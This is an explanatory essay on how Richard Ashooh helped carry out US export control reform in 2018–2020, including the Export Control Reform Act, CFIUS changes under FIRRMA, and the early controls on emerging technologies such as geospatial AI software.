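# Richard Ashooh on implementing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018

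## Ashooh's office and the export control system before 2018

Richard Ashooh was the US Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration from August 2017 to July 2020. The Assistant Secretary runs policy on dual-use exports, which are goods, software and know-how that have a civil use but can also serve a military or weapons purpose. During Ashooh's tenure, Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gave the export control system a permanent legal basis. It also passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA), which widened the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that reviews foreign investments for national security risk. According to a biography from PLI, a provider of legal training, Ashooh led the Commerce Department's work on ECRA and represented the department on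 CFIUS and in the negotiations over FIRRMA.

Ashooh had experience of both systems from the industry side before he took the job. He began as a Senate staff member working mainly on federal procurement, according to the Carsey School of Public Policy's *Richard Ashooh*, and then spent much of his career with an electronics group of the defence company Lockheed. The British company BAE Systems later bought the group, and CFIUS reviewed the purchase. After a post at the University System of New Hampshire, he won unanimous Senate confirmation, as Arab America's *Lebanese American Richard Ashooh Confirmed as Assistant Commerce Secretary* (2017) reported. He started at Commerce on August 14, 2017, according to ProPublica's *Richard "Rich" Ashooh* (2019). In 2020 he joined Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories. SEMICON Korea, an industry trade show, lists him as its corporate vice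 president of global trade and government affairs, so he has a commercial interest in his later testimony that he did not have in his earlier testimony.

At his nomination hearing, Ashooh used an example from colonial New Hampshire to illustrate the job. The British Crown reserved the colony's tallest pines for Royal Navy masts, and the colonists, who wanted to sell the timber, rioted. Ashooh's *Opening Statement before the Senate Banking Committee* (2017) calls the pines "the turbofan engines of their day" and treats the Crown's rule as, in effect, an export control that went badly for the king. He also said that commercial companies now drive areas of technology the national security establishment once led, and that his bureau had to deal with the resulting vulnerabilities while encouraging trade in the same technology.

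### How an export control works

Ashooh's predecessor, Kevin Wolf, defined export controls in *Modernizing Export Controls* (2018) as the rules that govern the export, reexport and transfer of goods, technology, software and services to particular destinations, users and uses, to serve national security and foreign policy aims. Wolf's examples show that the rules cover civil products because they can also have military uses. A machine tool that cuts parts for an airliner can also cut the skin of a missile, and a circuit that matters to a mobile-phone network may be critical to a military radar.

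Ashooh served in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the controls on such items and licenses their export. BIS does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it amended in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to tighten its limits on advanced AI chips. The State Department regulates the more sensitive military items.

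Ashooh described the system in full in the *Statement of Richard E. Ashooh* (2018), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on January 25, 2018. The testimony starts with the Commerce Control List, which defines each item by technical parameters. An entry for a machine tool, for example, might cover only models above a certain precision. Officials from several departments choose the threshold, and Ashooh called that choice a national security determination, one that marks the point at which an item becomes useful enough to a military to warrant control. Exporters can check a product against the threshold, but officials must understand a technology well enough to measure it before they can list it.

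Commercial products not on the list still come under the regulations, in a residual category that BIS calls EAR99. Companies can sell most of these without a licence, but not to sanctioned countries or parties, or for uses such as developing weapons of mass destruction.

Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination, its buyer and its intended use. The regulations treat countries differently, from close allies to embargoed states, so a company may need permission to ship a product to one country but not to another. BIS also keeps lists of end users and end uses of concern that trigger extra licence requirements. The best known is the Entity List. In oral testimony to a House subcommittee on March 15, 2018, printed in the House Financial Services Committee's *Evaluating CFIUS* (2018), Ashooh cited a prosecution that BIS and other agencies had just announced, of two people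 charged with conspiring to send controlled semiconductor components to a Chinese company on that list.

If a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. This "deemed export" rule matters most to laboratories, universities and engineering firms that hire from abroad. In *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) counted 1,320 deemed-export licence applications that BIS reviewed in 2019, about 4 percent of all its licence applications. Some 44 percent of the deemed-export applications concerned Chinese nationals.

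The Departments of Defense, State and Energy review licence applications alongside BIS and also clear changes to the regulations. Fergusson and colleagues describe a review procedure, dating from a 1995 executive order, that gives BIS nine days to act on an application or refer it to the other departments. They then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection, and one that recommends denial must give a legal basis for it.

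If the departments disagree, the chair of a working-level committee decides, and any department can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. Ashooh chaired that committee as part of his job, but its members settle cases by vote. A department that loses there can appeal to a board of cabinet secretaries and then to the president. The process is supposed to take no more than 90 days before a case reaches the president. Ashooh therefore had a lot of influence over how the system ran but much less power to change it on his own.

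The United States belongs to four multilateral regimes in which supplier countries agree on what to control: the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use items, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons. Ashooh told the Senate that controls are "significantly more effective" when countries adopt them together, because a buyer refused by one supplier then has fewer others to buy from.

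If a foreign company sells a comparable product, an American export control won't stop the buyer from getting one, and the American company will lose the sale. Fergusson and colleagues note that Congress has required officials to consider foreign availability since 1969. But joint controls depend on the consent of the countries involved. The Wassenaar Arrangement is looser than CoCom, the Cold War body it replaced, and its members cannot veto one another's exports.

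### What CFIUS reviews

Export controls restrict the transfer of technology, while CFIUS reviews foreign purchases of companies. President Ford created the committee in 1975, when oil-exporting countries were investing heavily in American assets, and a 1988 law let the president block a foreign acquisition without first declaring a national emergency. The Treasury chairs the committee, and Commerce is one of its nine voting members. By the time Ashooh testified in January 2018, he had reviewed almost 100 CFIUS cases.

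Before FIRRMA, the parties to a deal generally chose whether to notify CFIUS, though the committee could open a case itself. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2018 describes the process. The committee had 30 days for a review and, if needed, 45 more for an investigation. It could clear the deal, clear it on conditions that reduced the risk, or send it to the president, who had 15 days to decide. It would also clear a deal if other laws, such as export controls, dealt adequately with the risk. A cleared deal was safe from a second review except in unusual circumstances.

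Few cases end with a presidential order. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* lists President Trump's orders blocking a Chinese investment firm's purchase of the chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor in 2017 and Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm in 2018. Companies often abandon deals before the president acts, so the orders alone understate the committee's effect. In 2018, parties abandoned 18 notified deals after CFIUS either found no conditions that would resolve its concerns or proposed conditions they rejected.

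At the March hearing, Ashooh described CFIUS as a "transactional review" and said that export controls are "agnostic" to particular transactions. A CFIUS decision binds only the parties to one deal, while a new entry on the Commerce Control List binds everyone who holds the technology, including companies with no foreign buyer. Export controls therefore produce many more cases. Companies filed 229 notices with CFIUS in 2018, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Department of Commerce Licensing 2018 4th Quarter* reports an average of 2,476 licence approvals a month. But each CFIUS case takes far more work, and nearly three-quarters of the 237 notices filed in 2017 led to a full investigation.

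Suppose an American company designs a circuit for phone networks, and the Commerce Control List requires a licence to send either the circuit or its design to country X. If the company ships circuits to a customer in X, it needs an export licence. If it hires an engineer from X to work in its California laboratory, it needs a deemed-export licence before showing the engineer the design. CFIUS has no part in either case. If an investor from X then buys most of the company's shares, CFIUS can review the purchase, but the company needs no licence because no technology has moved. It would need one to give the new owner the design files later. Ashooh acknowledged this overlap in his January testimony and said the two systems should complement rather than duplicate each other.

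If the circuit is too new to be on the list, the company can ship it or show the design to the engineer without a licence, unless the country, the customer or the intended use triggers a licence requirement. CFIUS is then the only check left, and before August 2018 it could review only investments that gave the investor control of the company. An investor who gained access to the technology through a minority stake without control could avoid both export controls and CFIUS review.

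### Why Congress changed the law

Part of the reason was the long-overdue need to replace an expired statute. The regulations grew out of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress repeatedly allowed to lapse and which expired for the last time in August 2001. Presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and invoking the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Apart from one ten-month renewal of the old statute, the system ran on emergency powers from 1994 until 2018. Wolf told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2018 that the rules still rested on a 2001 executive order and an annual presidential notice continuing the emergency. The controls were enforceable throughout, but routine trade regulation depended on an emergency that no one expected to end.

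Concern about China made reform urgent. The Senate Banking Committee's *Crapo Statement at CFIUS Reform Hearing, Part II* (2018) records the view of FIRRMA's Senate sponsors, John Cornyn and Dianne Feinstein, that China was exploiting gaps in both CFIUS and the export control system to acquire dual-use technology. Eric Chewning, the Defense Department's witness at the March hearing, pointed out that industrial espionage is plainly illegal, but buying an American company for its technology and know-how may not be.

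*China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (Brown and Singh, 2018), a Pentagon study, found that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 percent of all US venture deals between 2015 and 2017, a record level. Venture deals finance young companies, often through small stakes, so they were the investments most likely to fall outside a test based on control. The percentage counts deals, which indicates how much access Chinese investors might have had to new technology, but it does not measure how much technology they obtained.

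CFIUS had other gaps. Its jurisdiction depended on the purchase of a US business, so a foreign buyer could acquire empty land beside a military base without review. Chewning told the House Financial Services Committee that if the land "had a lemonade stand on it", CFIUS could potentially intervene.

On the export side, the problem was more a lack of attention than a lack of legal power. Since 2012, BIS had been able to control an unlisted technology without waiting for public comment or for agreement among the regimes, provided that it later proposed the control to them. But according to Wolf, the government made no regular effort to look for such technologies in the commercial world. During his time in office, the departments spent years revising the lists of military items and never had the resources to review the dual-use list as thoroughly.

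Wolf, who had helped to create the quick-control power, admitted that when his colleagues studied particular emerging technologies, among them driverless vehicles and additive manufacturing (3D printing), they found it very hard to work out which parts posed a threat that a control could address. He warned that too broad a control would push research abroad and too narrow a one would lose a military advantage. Congress could order officials to search harder, but it could do little to make that judgement easier.

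*U.S. Export Controls Past, Present and Future* records that both laws passed as parts of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019. President Trump signed the act on August 13, 2018, the date the Congressional Research Service's *CFIUS Reform Under FIRRMA* (2020) gives for FIRRMA. ECRA, which has no expiry date, repealed and replaced the 1979 act and required the president to set up an interagency process for controlling "emerging and foundational technologies". FIRRMA extended CFIUS review to certain property purchases near sensitive government sites and to some investments that give a foreign buyer no control.

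## The 2018 debate over CFIUS and export controls

FIRRMA's sponsors introduced the bill in November 2017, and much of the argument over it concerned a clause that would have let CFIUS review some transfers of technology out of the United States. Until then, export controls had mainly governed such transfers. Wolf (2018) set out the clause's wording in *Perspectives on Reform of the CFIUS Review Process*, his testimony to a House subcommittee. CFIUS would gain jurisdiction whenever a "critical technology company" contributed both intellectual property and "associated support" to a foreign person through an arrangement such as a joint venture (a business that two companies set up together). The clause exempted ordinary dealings with customers.

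Heath Tarbert, the Treasury official responsible for CFIUS, told the House Financial Services Committee in March that the clause was aimed at "an acquisition by another name". CFIUS could already review a joint venture if the American partner put a whole business into it. But if that partner supplied only the designs and the help needed to use them, the foreign partner could build a copy of the business abroad without a review. Tarbert said companies had restructured acquisitions as joint ventures to avoid CFIUS. Some parties had told CFIUS they would restructure if it refused approval, according to his April testimony in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Perspectives on Reform of the CFIUS Review Process* (2019).

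Large technology companies feared that the clause would create a second export control system beside the first. Ed Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee and had introduced the House export control bill, thought the existing system was best placed to lead the response to China.

### Ashooh's testimony, January to April

Ashooh testified for FIRRMA at the Senate hearing on January 25, just after the White House endorsed the bill. In his written statement, Ashooh (2018) welcomed its provisions on funding, sharing information with allies, and mandatory filings by investors controlled by foreign governments. He also asked Congress not to signal that the United States had stopped encouraging foreign investment.

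Ashooh's one specific objection was to the threshold for those compulsory filings, which the bill set at a 25 percent stake in a US business. He called this too high because investors could easily structure a deal to stay below it, and he asked for a lower figure without naming one.

Ashooh warned that unnecessary overlap between CFIUS and export controls could "overburden the CFIUS process" and partly duplicate the wider coverage export controls already provided. He still expected FIRRMA to strike the right balance "if implemented appropriately".

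That statement did not mention joint ventures. The law firm Covington's *White House Support for CFIUS Reform and Affirmation of U.S. Open Investment* (2018) reports that the administration's three witnesses supported extending CFIUS's authority to joint ventures, even where the American company contributed only technology and support. According to Covington, Tarbert and Chewning argued for the change, and Ashooh added that CFIUS would not take on the new powers until it had the regulations and resources to use them.

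For the House hearing on March 15, Ashooh (2018) submitted much the same statement, but without the sentence about FIRRMA striking the right balance. In his oral remarks he asked Congress to keep the two authorities "distinct".

Denny Heck, one of FIRRMA's sponsors, asked what gap would remain if Congress updated only export controls. Ashooh answered that CFIUS had too little power to work with allied governments, a problem unrelated to outbound technology. Warren Davidson asked why CFIUS should control intellectual property that Commerce already controlled. Ashooh replied that the issue was less the technology than how it was acquired, because CFIUS had trouble reaching "a lot of innovative transactions". This was the closest he came to defending the joint-venture clause in his own words. Later in the hearing, he pointed out that blocking a deal does not necessarily stop the technology from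 moving.

The hearing also showed why Ashooh warned about overburdening CFIUS. The subcommittee's chairman, Andy Barr, cited an estimate that FIRRMA could raise CFIUS's caseload to 10,000, more than 40 times the 2017 total. Tarbert wanted to narrow the bill so that CFIUS would see only the deals most likely to raise concerns. Ashooh said that very few Commerce employees worked on CFIUS alone, so a large increase would strain his whole organisation. In April he added that about 30 engineers and scientists handled technical questions for both CFIUS cases and export licences. Many joint-venture filings would therefore have taken up the time of the experts BIS needed to identify new technologies to control.

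By the third hearing, on April 26, the administration and the sponsors were working on amendments. Ashooh told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the latest draft did "a very good job" of separating the two systems and "specifically carved out" export controls. Covington (2018) took his comments as a sign of momentum towards handling outbound transfers through export controls instead of CFIUS.

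Robert Latta, the subcommittee's chairman, asked at the same hearing what the lower filing threshold should be, and was told 10 percent. The printed record attributes the answer to Tarbert, but it may have been Ashooh's, since Latta was quoting Ashooh's testimony and the speaker argued from "an export control perspective". The speaker's reason was that more filings would let export control officials examine more deals. This is somewhat at odds with the warning about overload, although a lower threshold for government-controlled investors would presumably add far fewer cases than a general review of joint ventures.

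Ashooh's position changed little over the three months, less than the bill did. Throughout, he supported FIRRMA, objected to the 25 percent threshold and wanted the two systems to complement each other. He never opposed the joint-venture clause in public, but his administration had endorsed the bill, which gave him good reason not to. The sentence he dropped in March might reflect a private doubt about the clause.

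### A wider CFIUS or a better list

In April, Ashooh gave the best argument for relying on export controls. Several companies usually hold a sensitive technology, so if CFIUS blocks the sale of one company, a foreign buyer can try to buy another. An export control on the technology applies to every company that holds it, and it also covers transfers through joint ventures.

Wolf made a similar argument against the joint-venture clause. Because of the exemption for ordinary customers, a company could have sold a foreign buyer the same unlisted technology that CFIUS would have reviewed in a joint venture. Wolf argued that if a technology was sensitive enough to justify blocking a venture, the government should control its release in any kind of deal.

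He also thought the clause far too broad. It covered any company that produced, serviced or traded in a critical technology, even if the venture was unrelated to that technology. A company that serviced one listed machine tool could have come under CFIUS jurisdiction for a venture in unrelated software. And because "critical technology" included emerging technologies that were not on any list, some companies could not have known whether the clause applied to them. Wolf expected cautious companies to file for harmless deals, and foreign partners to avoid the delay by working with companies elsewhere. As an example of the damage broad controls could do, he cited the government's controls on commercial satellites, which it later had to narrow.

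Trey Hollingsworth, a Republican congressman from Indiana, worried that restricting foreign ventures could slow American companies' development of new technology. He said these companies sell older technology abroad and spend the proceeds on developing the next generation.

Supporters of a wider CFIUS answered the argument for lists well by pointing out that officials can only list what they have already identified. Chewning, the Defense Department's witness, called export controls the first line of defence and CFIUS the "backstop", which could catch a technology that "should have been on the list but wasn't". CFIUS could also attach conditions to a deal instead of blocking it. Chewning said export controls could not necessarily do this, although BIS does put conditions on licences. In Wolf's generous statement of this side's case, technology changes faster than regulations and the government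 "does not know what it does not know", so it should be able to examine most transactions.

To show the urgency, Robert Pittenger, FIRRMA's House sponsor, said that Chinese investment had grown from about $4 billion in 2010 to $46 billion in 2016, and that Chinese buyers had acquired 43 semiconductor companies since 2015, 20 of them in the United States. These figures show how much China wanted the technology. But they give little information about joint ventures, and CFIUS could already review the purchase of an American chip company.

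Wolf's objections to the drafting were strong, but a narrower clause could have met many of them. Tarbert was already offering to exclude ventures that other licensing rules covered. Unlisted technology is a harder problem, and export controls only partly solve it. Ashooh told the April hearing that BIS could use its power to impose controls quickly. But officials must first hear of the technology, and in March he had described inventors, "two people in a garage", who know nothing about CFIUS or export controls. CFIUS could also miss deals, because it relied mostly on companies to report them.

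### What Congress enacted

Congress left the joint-venture clause out of the final FIRRMA and provided for controls on new technologies in section 1758 of ECRA. Royce's bill contained an earlier version of section 1758 in its section 109, which Wolf had recommended at the April hearing as the way to resolve the dispute.

CFIUS's new power over non-controlling investments applies to businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It applies only if the investor also gains a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a role in important decisions.

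FIRRMA required government-linked investors to file with CFIUS when acquiring a "substantial interest." It left the threshold to regulation but excluded voting stakes below 10 percent. The Treasury later set the threshold at 25 percent, which Ashooh had called too high. Its rule applies only if a foreign government also holds at least 49 percent of the investor.

### Section 1758, step by step

The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy take part in the section 1758 process, with other agencies where appropriate. They look for emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security and that existing controls do not cover.

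The officials must draw on public information, classified intelligence, advice from Commerce's technical advisory committees and information from CFIUS cases. The CFIUS information brings some of Chewning's backstop into the export control system. If CFIUS reviewers find that one company has a worrying technology that isn't on the control list, the departments can consider a control that would apply to every company that has it.

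They must then weigh three factors:

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology
- what effect a control would have on its development in the United States
- how well a control would limit its spread to other countries

Foreign availability, which officials already had to consider, counts against a control. The choice is harder when the United States is well ahead, because a control is then most likely to work but also falls on the companies whose research created the lead. Section 1758 contains no formula for weighing the factors and no requirement to reject a control because of a bad result on one of them.

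The process must include a public comment period, which Wolf wanted partly because companies can use it to point out wording that would catch harmless products. Commerce can also impose interim controls. For example, BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it that specified exports now need a licence, without publishing a rule.

Once the process has identified a technology, Commerce must establish "appropriate" controls on it. It decides how strict to make them after considering the countries already under restrictions and the likely uses and users. At a minimum, it must require a licence for any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. For most other countries, Commerce can decide whether to require a licence.

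One exception is that Commerce need not require a licence when a company sells a finished product and its associated technology on terms generally available to its customers. This resembles the customer exemption that Wolf had criticised in the joint-venture clause, but Commerce can choose not to grant this one. A small part of that clause also remains. If a joint venture applies for a licence, Commerce can demand the names of foreign persons with significant stakes in the foreign partner.

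Finally, the State Department must propose that the relevant multilateral regime control each identified technology. If the regime has not done so after three years, the responsible department can decide whether national security justifies keeping the U.S. control unilaterally. The United States can act alone at first, but it has to seek the joint controls that Ashooh had told the Senate were more effective.

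### How a new control changes a CFIUS filing

At the April hearing Ashooh said that the definitions used by CFIUS and the export control system "should synch up". FIRRMA aligns them by drawing its definition of critical technologies largely from existing control lists. The definition includes military items, many of the dual-use items on the Commerce Control List, certain nuclear items and dangerous biological agents. It also includes any emerging or foundational technology controlled under section 1758. When BIS controls a technology under that section, the technology becomes a critical technology for CFIUS without a separate decision by the committee.

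Suppose a start-up has designed a new kind of sensor that is not on any control list. An investor from country X buys 8 percent of the company and takes a seat on its board. The start-up has no role in critical infrastructure and holds no sensitive personal data, and the stake gives the investor no control, so CFIUS has no jurisdiction. The start-up can also show the investor its designs, unless the investor or the intended use triggers a licence requirement. CFIUS depends on the same list as BIS for small stakes like this one, so it cannot review them when the technology is missing from that list.

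BIS then controls the sensor technology under section 1758 and requires a licence to export it to X. A second investor from X, with no links to the first, offers to buy 8 percent on the same terms. CFIUS now has jurisdiction over the deal. Under the filing rule that has applied since October 2020, the parties must also notify CFIUS at least 30 days before closing, because the start-up would need a licence to export its technology to the investor. They can file a short declaration instead of a full notice. The start-up also needs an export licence before it shows the designs to the new board member.

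If the second investor came instead from an allied country that needed no licence, and no foreign government had a substantial interest, CFIUS could still review the deal but the parties would not have to file. If the investor from X took 8 percent with no board seat, no access to technical information and no part in decisions, the deal would stay outside CFIUS's jurisdiction even after the listing.

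Once the new control takes effect, the start-up also needs a licence to give the first investor any more of the controlled technology, but it cannot take back the designs it has already shared.

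## Putting the law into effect, August 2018 to July 2020

Section 1758 required officials to identify emerging and foundational technologies but did not name any. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took its first public step on November 19, 2018, three months after the law passed, by publishing *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). This was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for comment before an agency drafts a rule, so it imposed no controls. Ashooh's deputy, Matthew Borman, signed it.

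### The notice of November 2018

BIS named 14 "representative" categories in which it would look for technologies to control: biotechnology; artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning; positioning, navigation and timing; microprocessors; advanced computing; data analytics; quantum information and sensing; logistics; additive manufacturing; robotics; brain-computer interfaces; hypersonics; advanced materials; and advanced surveillance. Some, such as hypersonics, have obvious military uses, but others covered much ordinary business software. Data analytics, for example, included "visualization".

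The AI entry covered nearly the whole field. Its 11 parts were neural networks and deep learning, evolutionary computation, reinforcement learning, computer vision, expert systems, speech and audio processing, natural language processing, planning, audio and video manipulation, cloud technologies and chipsets. BIS gave everyday examples such as machine translation, scheduling and game playing.

BIS already regulated technology in these categories, but companies could export it to most countries without a licence. BIS said it did not intend to extend its jurisdiction to fundamental research or to change existing entries on the Commerce Control List.

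It asked the public seven questions:

- how to define emerging technology
- what criteria would pick out the technologies important to national security
- what sources could help to identify them
- which other categories deserved review
- how far the United States and other countries had developed them
- how particular controls would affect American technological leadership
- what other approaches to consider, including how mature a technology should be before officials consider a control

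BIS also asked whether to treat emerging and foundational technologies as separate types, and promised another notice on foundational technologies. Neither the notice nor ECRA defined "emerging", as Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* pointed out. BIS extended the comment deadline from December 19, 2018, to January 10, 2019, according to Trade Practitioner's *Commerce Extends Deadline for Public Comments to Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2018).

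### What the commenters objected to

BIS received more than 230 comments, according to the US-China Business Council's *Defining “Emerging Technologies”*. Many companies and advocacy groups thought the categories were far too broad and doubted that many of the technologies in them were still emerging. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote that many of the listed technologies had been in development for decades and already had mass-market uses. Roll Call's *What counts as ‘foundational’ tech?* quotes that comment and one from Toyota, which warned that companies might move research out of the country if the United States imposed controls that other countries did not. Toyota asked for the narrowest and most precise technical criteria possible.

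Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wrote to Ashooh personally to ask for narrow controls adopted jointly with allies. It used one example from the chip industry to support both requests. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office found that American rules on exporting semiconductor technology to China were too vague about the level of technology a company could sell. Other Wassenaar members did not enforce similar controls, so Chinese buyers could still get the equipment, and American manufacturers lost market share to Japanese ones.

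The letter also cited the strict controls on commercial satellites. Jeremy Pelter (2021) of BIS later reported, in *Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter*, that the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005, after the government began to treat satellites as munitions in 1999. Other factors also affected the market in those years, and the estimates of lost sales came from the companies themselves. But the case is good evidence that a unilateral control can hurt the industry it covers.

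Sam Weiss Evans (2019) pointed out in *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce* that up to four years can pass between when a technology is identified and when other countries adopt it as a joint control. Evans therefore advised formally defining only the narrowest band of technology that the United States could be sure of possessing alone for that long. Few of the technologies in the notice would have met that standard.

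The complaint about breadth partly misread BIS, which had described where it would search, not what it would restrict. Nova Daly (2019), a former Treasury official who had run CFIUS, told the Senate that according to BIS any controls would apply only to a "narrow and meaningful subset" of the categories. But BIS had given the commenters no draft parameters, so a company that made image-recognition software could not tell whether officials were worried about its product or something else, and could only argue in general terms.

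### Ashooh's remarks in July 2019

At the BIS annual conference in Washington in July 2019, a technology executive asked Ashooh how the department would keep its controls from covering material freely available on open-source platforms, which companies routinely use to build new products. "You've just summed up our challenges," Ashooh replied. According to Roll Call, he said that "controls will be iterative", meaning that BIS would impose them in steps. He said the department would not write precise definitions of emerging and foundational technologies and then base categorical controls on them.

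This was consistent with the threshold-based list he had described in January 2018. It also addressed the fear that BIS would restrict all of AI or all of robotics. The drawback was that companies and their investors could not predict which technology BIS would control next. This mattered to investors because each new control could also create a duty to file with CFIUS.

Ashooh admitted that open-source technology was difficult to control but offered no solution. A control cannot recall code that anyone can download, and a loosely worded one might cover commercial products that contain such code. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University researcher, was more pessimistic at a hearing later that month, the record of which appears in the Senate Banking Committee's *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020). He said that AI researchers usually post their advances online and that attempts to control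 code exports are "usually futile". Of the three ingredients of machine learning (data, algorithms and computing power), he thought export controls were best suited to computing power, because it depends on physical chips.

At the same conference, Nazak Nikakhtar, the acting under secretary in charge of BIS, put more weight on speed, saying the United States was "neck and neck" with its competitors and had to act quickly. When several people asked for 90 days to comment on the proposed rules, she replied that a longer period would leave the government "inundated with comments". Her position is compatible with Ashooh's, since an agency can take small steps quickly. But industry comments were one of the few ways BIS could learn whether foreign companies sold the same technology.

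The most specific promise came from unnamed BIS officials, who said that a proposed rule on emerging technologies would appear in "weeks, not months", according to Pillsbury's *Update on U.S. Government Review of “Emerging and Foundational” Technologies*. They also described a three-part review of AI to check whether existing controls still covered new processors, look for uncontrolled AI technologies, and identify very specialised applications that needed a control.

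The public record contains little of Ashooh's own views during the rulemaking, and these conference remarks are the most substantial part of it. He had testified three times in the first four months of 2018. When the Senate Banking Committee reviewed ECRA on July 18, 2019, no one from the administration appeared, and Senator Jon Tester complained that senators had nobody to question about how the law was working.

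### What BIS controlled

By then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published one set of controls, in a final rule of May 23, 2019, titled *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies Agreed at Wassenaar Arrangement*. The rule added five technologies to the Commerce Control List: certain microwave transistors, software that restores a chip's operation after an electromagnetic pulse, post-quantum cryptography, underwater hydrophones, and aircraft designed to launch space rockets. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on all five at their 2018 plenary meeting, before the comment period on the November notice closed, so the public comments cannot have influenced the choice.

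The work that depended on the notice was repeatedly delayed. In July 2019, 11 months after ECRA passed, the Commerce Department was still setting up a technical advisory committee on emerging technologies, according to WorldECR (2019). At the end of October, BIS official Eileen Albanese hoped to publish rules on emerging technologies "shortly" and the notice on foundational technologies by the end of the year (Fortnam, 2019, *Commerce official lays out regulatory schedule on export controls for new technologies*). In an analysis on JD Supra, one law firm had expected a proposed rule on foundational technologies in early 2019.

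On January 6, 2020, BIS published a control on a kind of AI software. It covered programs specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of machine-learning model often used to recognise objects in pictures, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds (sets of measured points that map a surface). Wolf, Emme and Monjay, in *A Look At New Limits On Geospatial Imagery Software Exports*, called it the first dual-use control aimed explicitly at AI software. A program falls under the control only if it does all four of the following:

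1. It has a graphical interface in which a user marks objects, such as vehicles or houses, to produce positive and negative samples.
2. It adjusts the positive samples to a common scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network on the samples to detect the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in new imagery by matching rotational patterns.

Suppose an analyst wants to find a certain type of truck in satellite photographs. A program would need a licence if it let the analyst outline some trucks and some things that are not trucks, standardised the truck images, trained a network on them, and then used the network to search a new photograph for trucks facing in any direction. A program that trained a network on images someone had already labelled, with no interface for marking them, would fail the first test and stay outside the control. A program for reading X-rays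 would also be outside the control, because it does not analyse geospatial imagery.

BIS had started with AI as one of 14 categories and ended by controlling a single product type within computer vision. This was the sort of narrow, technical control that Toyota had asked for and that Ashooh's remarks implied. Even so, Wolf and colleagues found the wording unclear. BIS had not defined "geospatial", so the term might include laser scans from a car or a panoramic phone video with location data. "Rotational patterns" might refer to a common feature of image-recognition software. The control's four parameters did not settle its scope even though BIS was describing a finished product, which it could not have done for most of the technologies in its notice.

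The licence requirement took effect at once for every destination except Canada. It also applied to releases of source code to most foreign nationals working in the United States on temporary visas, even an engineer who had written the code.

BIS imposed this control under the 2012 quick-control power that Wolf had helped to create, not under section 1758. The power lets BIS put an unlisted item in a temporary category while officials decide on a permanent classification. The government then has three years to persuade the relevant multilateral regime to adopt the control, as it does under section 1758.

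Wolf and colleagues did not know why BIS had chosen the older power. They suspected that officials wanted an immediate control and thought section 1758 required them to publish a proposed rule first. That is plausible, although section 1758 also allows interim controls. The choice made little difference to exporters, but it meant that the best example of a quick control on an emerging technology did not come from the new process.

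### What was missing when Ashooh left

Pelter, acting head of BIS in 2021, counted 37 emerging technologies that the bureau had controlled since ECRA passed, in rules of May 2019, January 2020, June 2020 and October 2020. The May 2019 rule covered five of them, and the January 2020 rule covered one, the geospatial software. Gibson Dunn (2020) counted six categories in the October rule, which leaves 25 for June 2020. The June rule carried out decisions of the Australia Group, and most of its additions were chemicals that can be used to make chemical weapons.

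BIS had therefore controlled 31 of the 37 by the time Ashooh left in July 2020. This respectable total is a poor measure of progress on the November notice, because two-thirds of it comes from one rule on chemical precursors, which the multilateral regimes have traditionally controlled. Officials had promised a proposed rule within weeks on technologies drawn from the 14 categories, but it had not appeared after a year.

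When Ashooh left in July 2020, BIS had not controlled any foundational technologies or asked the public about them. On August 27, 2020, it published a notice asking for comments. In the main passage, quoted in Wolf's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021), BIS said it would review items that exporters could still send without a licence to countries under an arms embargo, including China. It would look especially at items that foreign buyers had tried to obtain illegally, because such attempts might show that a foreign military depended on American technology.

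Eric Hirschhorn, who had headed BIS under President Obama, explained to the Senate in July 2019 why foundational technologies are hard to control. It may be too late to restrict them, because foreign companies already sell them and governments have often lifted the old restrictions. China bought large numbers of older chips for consumer products, for example, and could probably buy them elsewhere if American suppliers stopped selling. For emerging technologies, it may instead be too early to write a precise rule, because nobody yet knows their uses. In May 2022 BIS proposed to stop distinguishing between the two types, according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction*.

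### The dispute over delay

Criticism grew after Ashooh left. In June 2021 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress set up, reported that Commerce had "failed" in its duties on emerging and foundational technologies, according to Export Compliance Daily (2021). Ten Republican senators, including John Cornyn, one of FIRRMA's sponsors, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that year to demand faster work. In the letter, quoted in ITPro's *Senators want the feds to identify tech to keep away from China*, they warned that neither export controls nor investment screening would work properly while the lists remained incomplete. In November 2021 the commission recommended giving the job of identifying these technologies to a new group under the Secretary of Defense, according to the compliance consultant Alex Cotoia.

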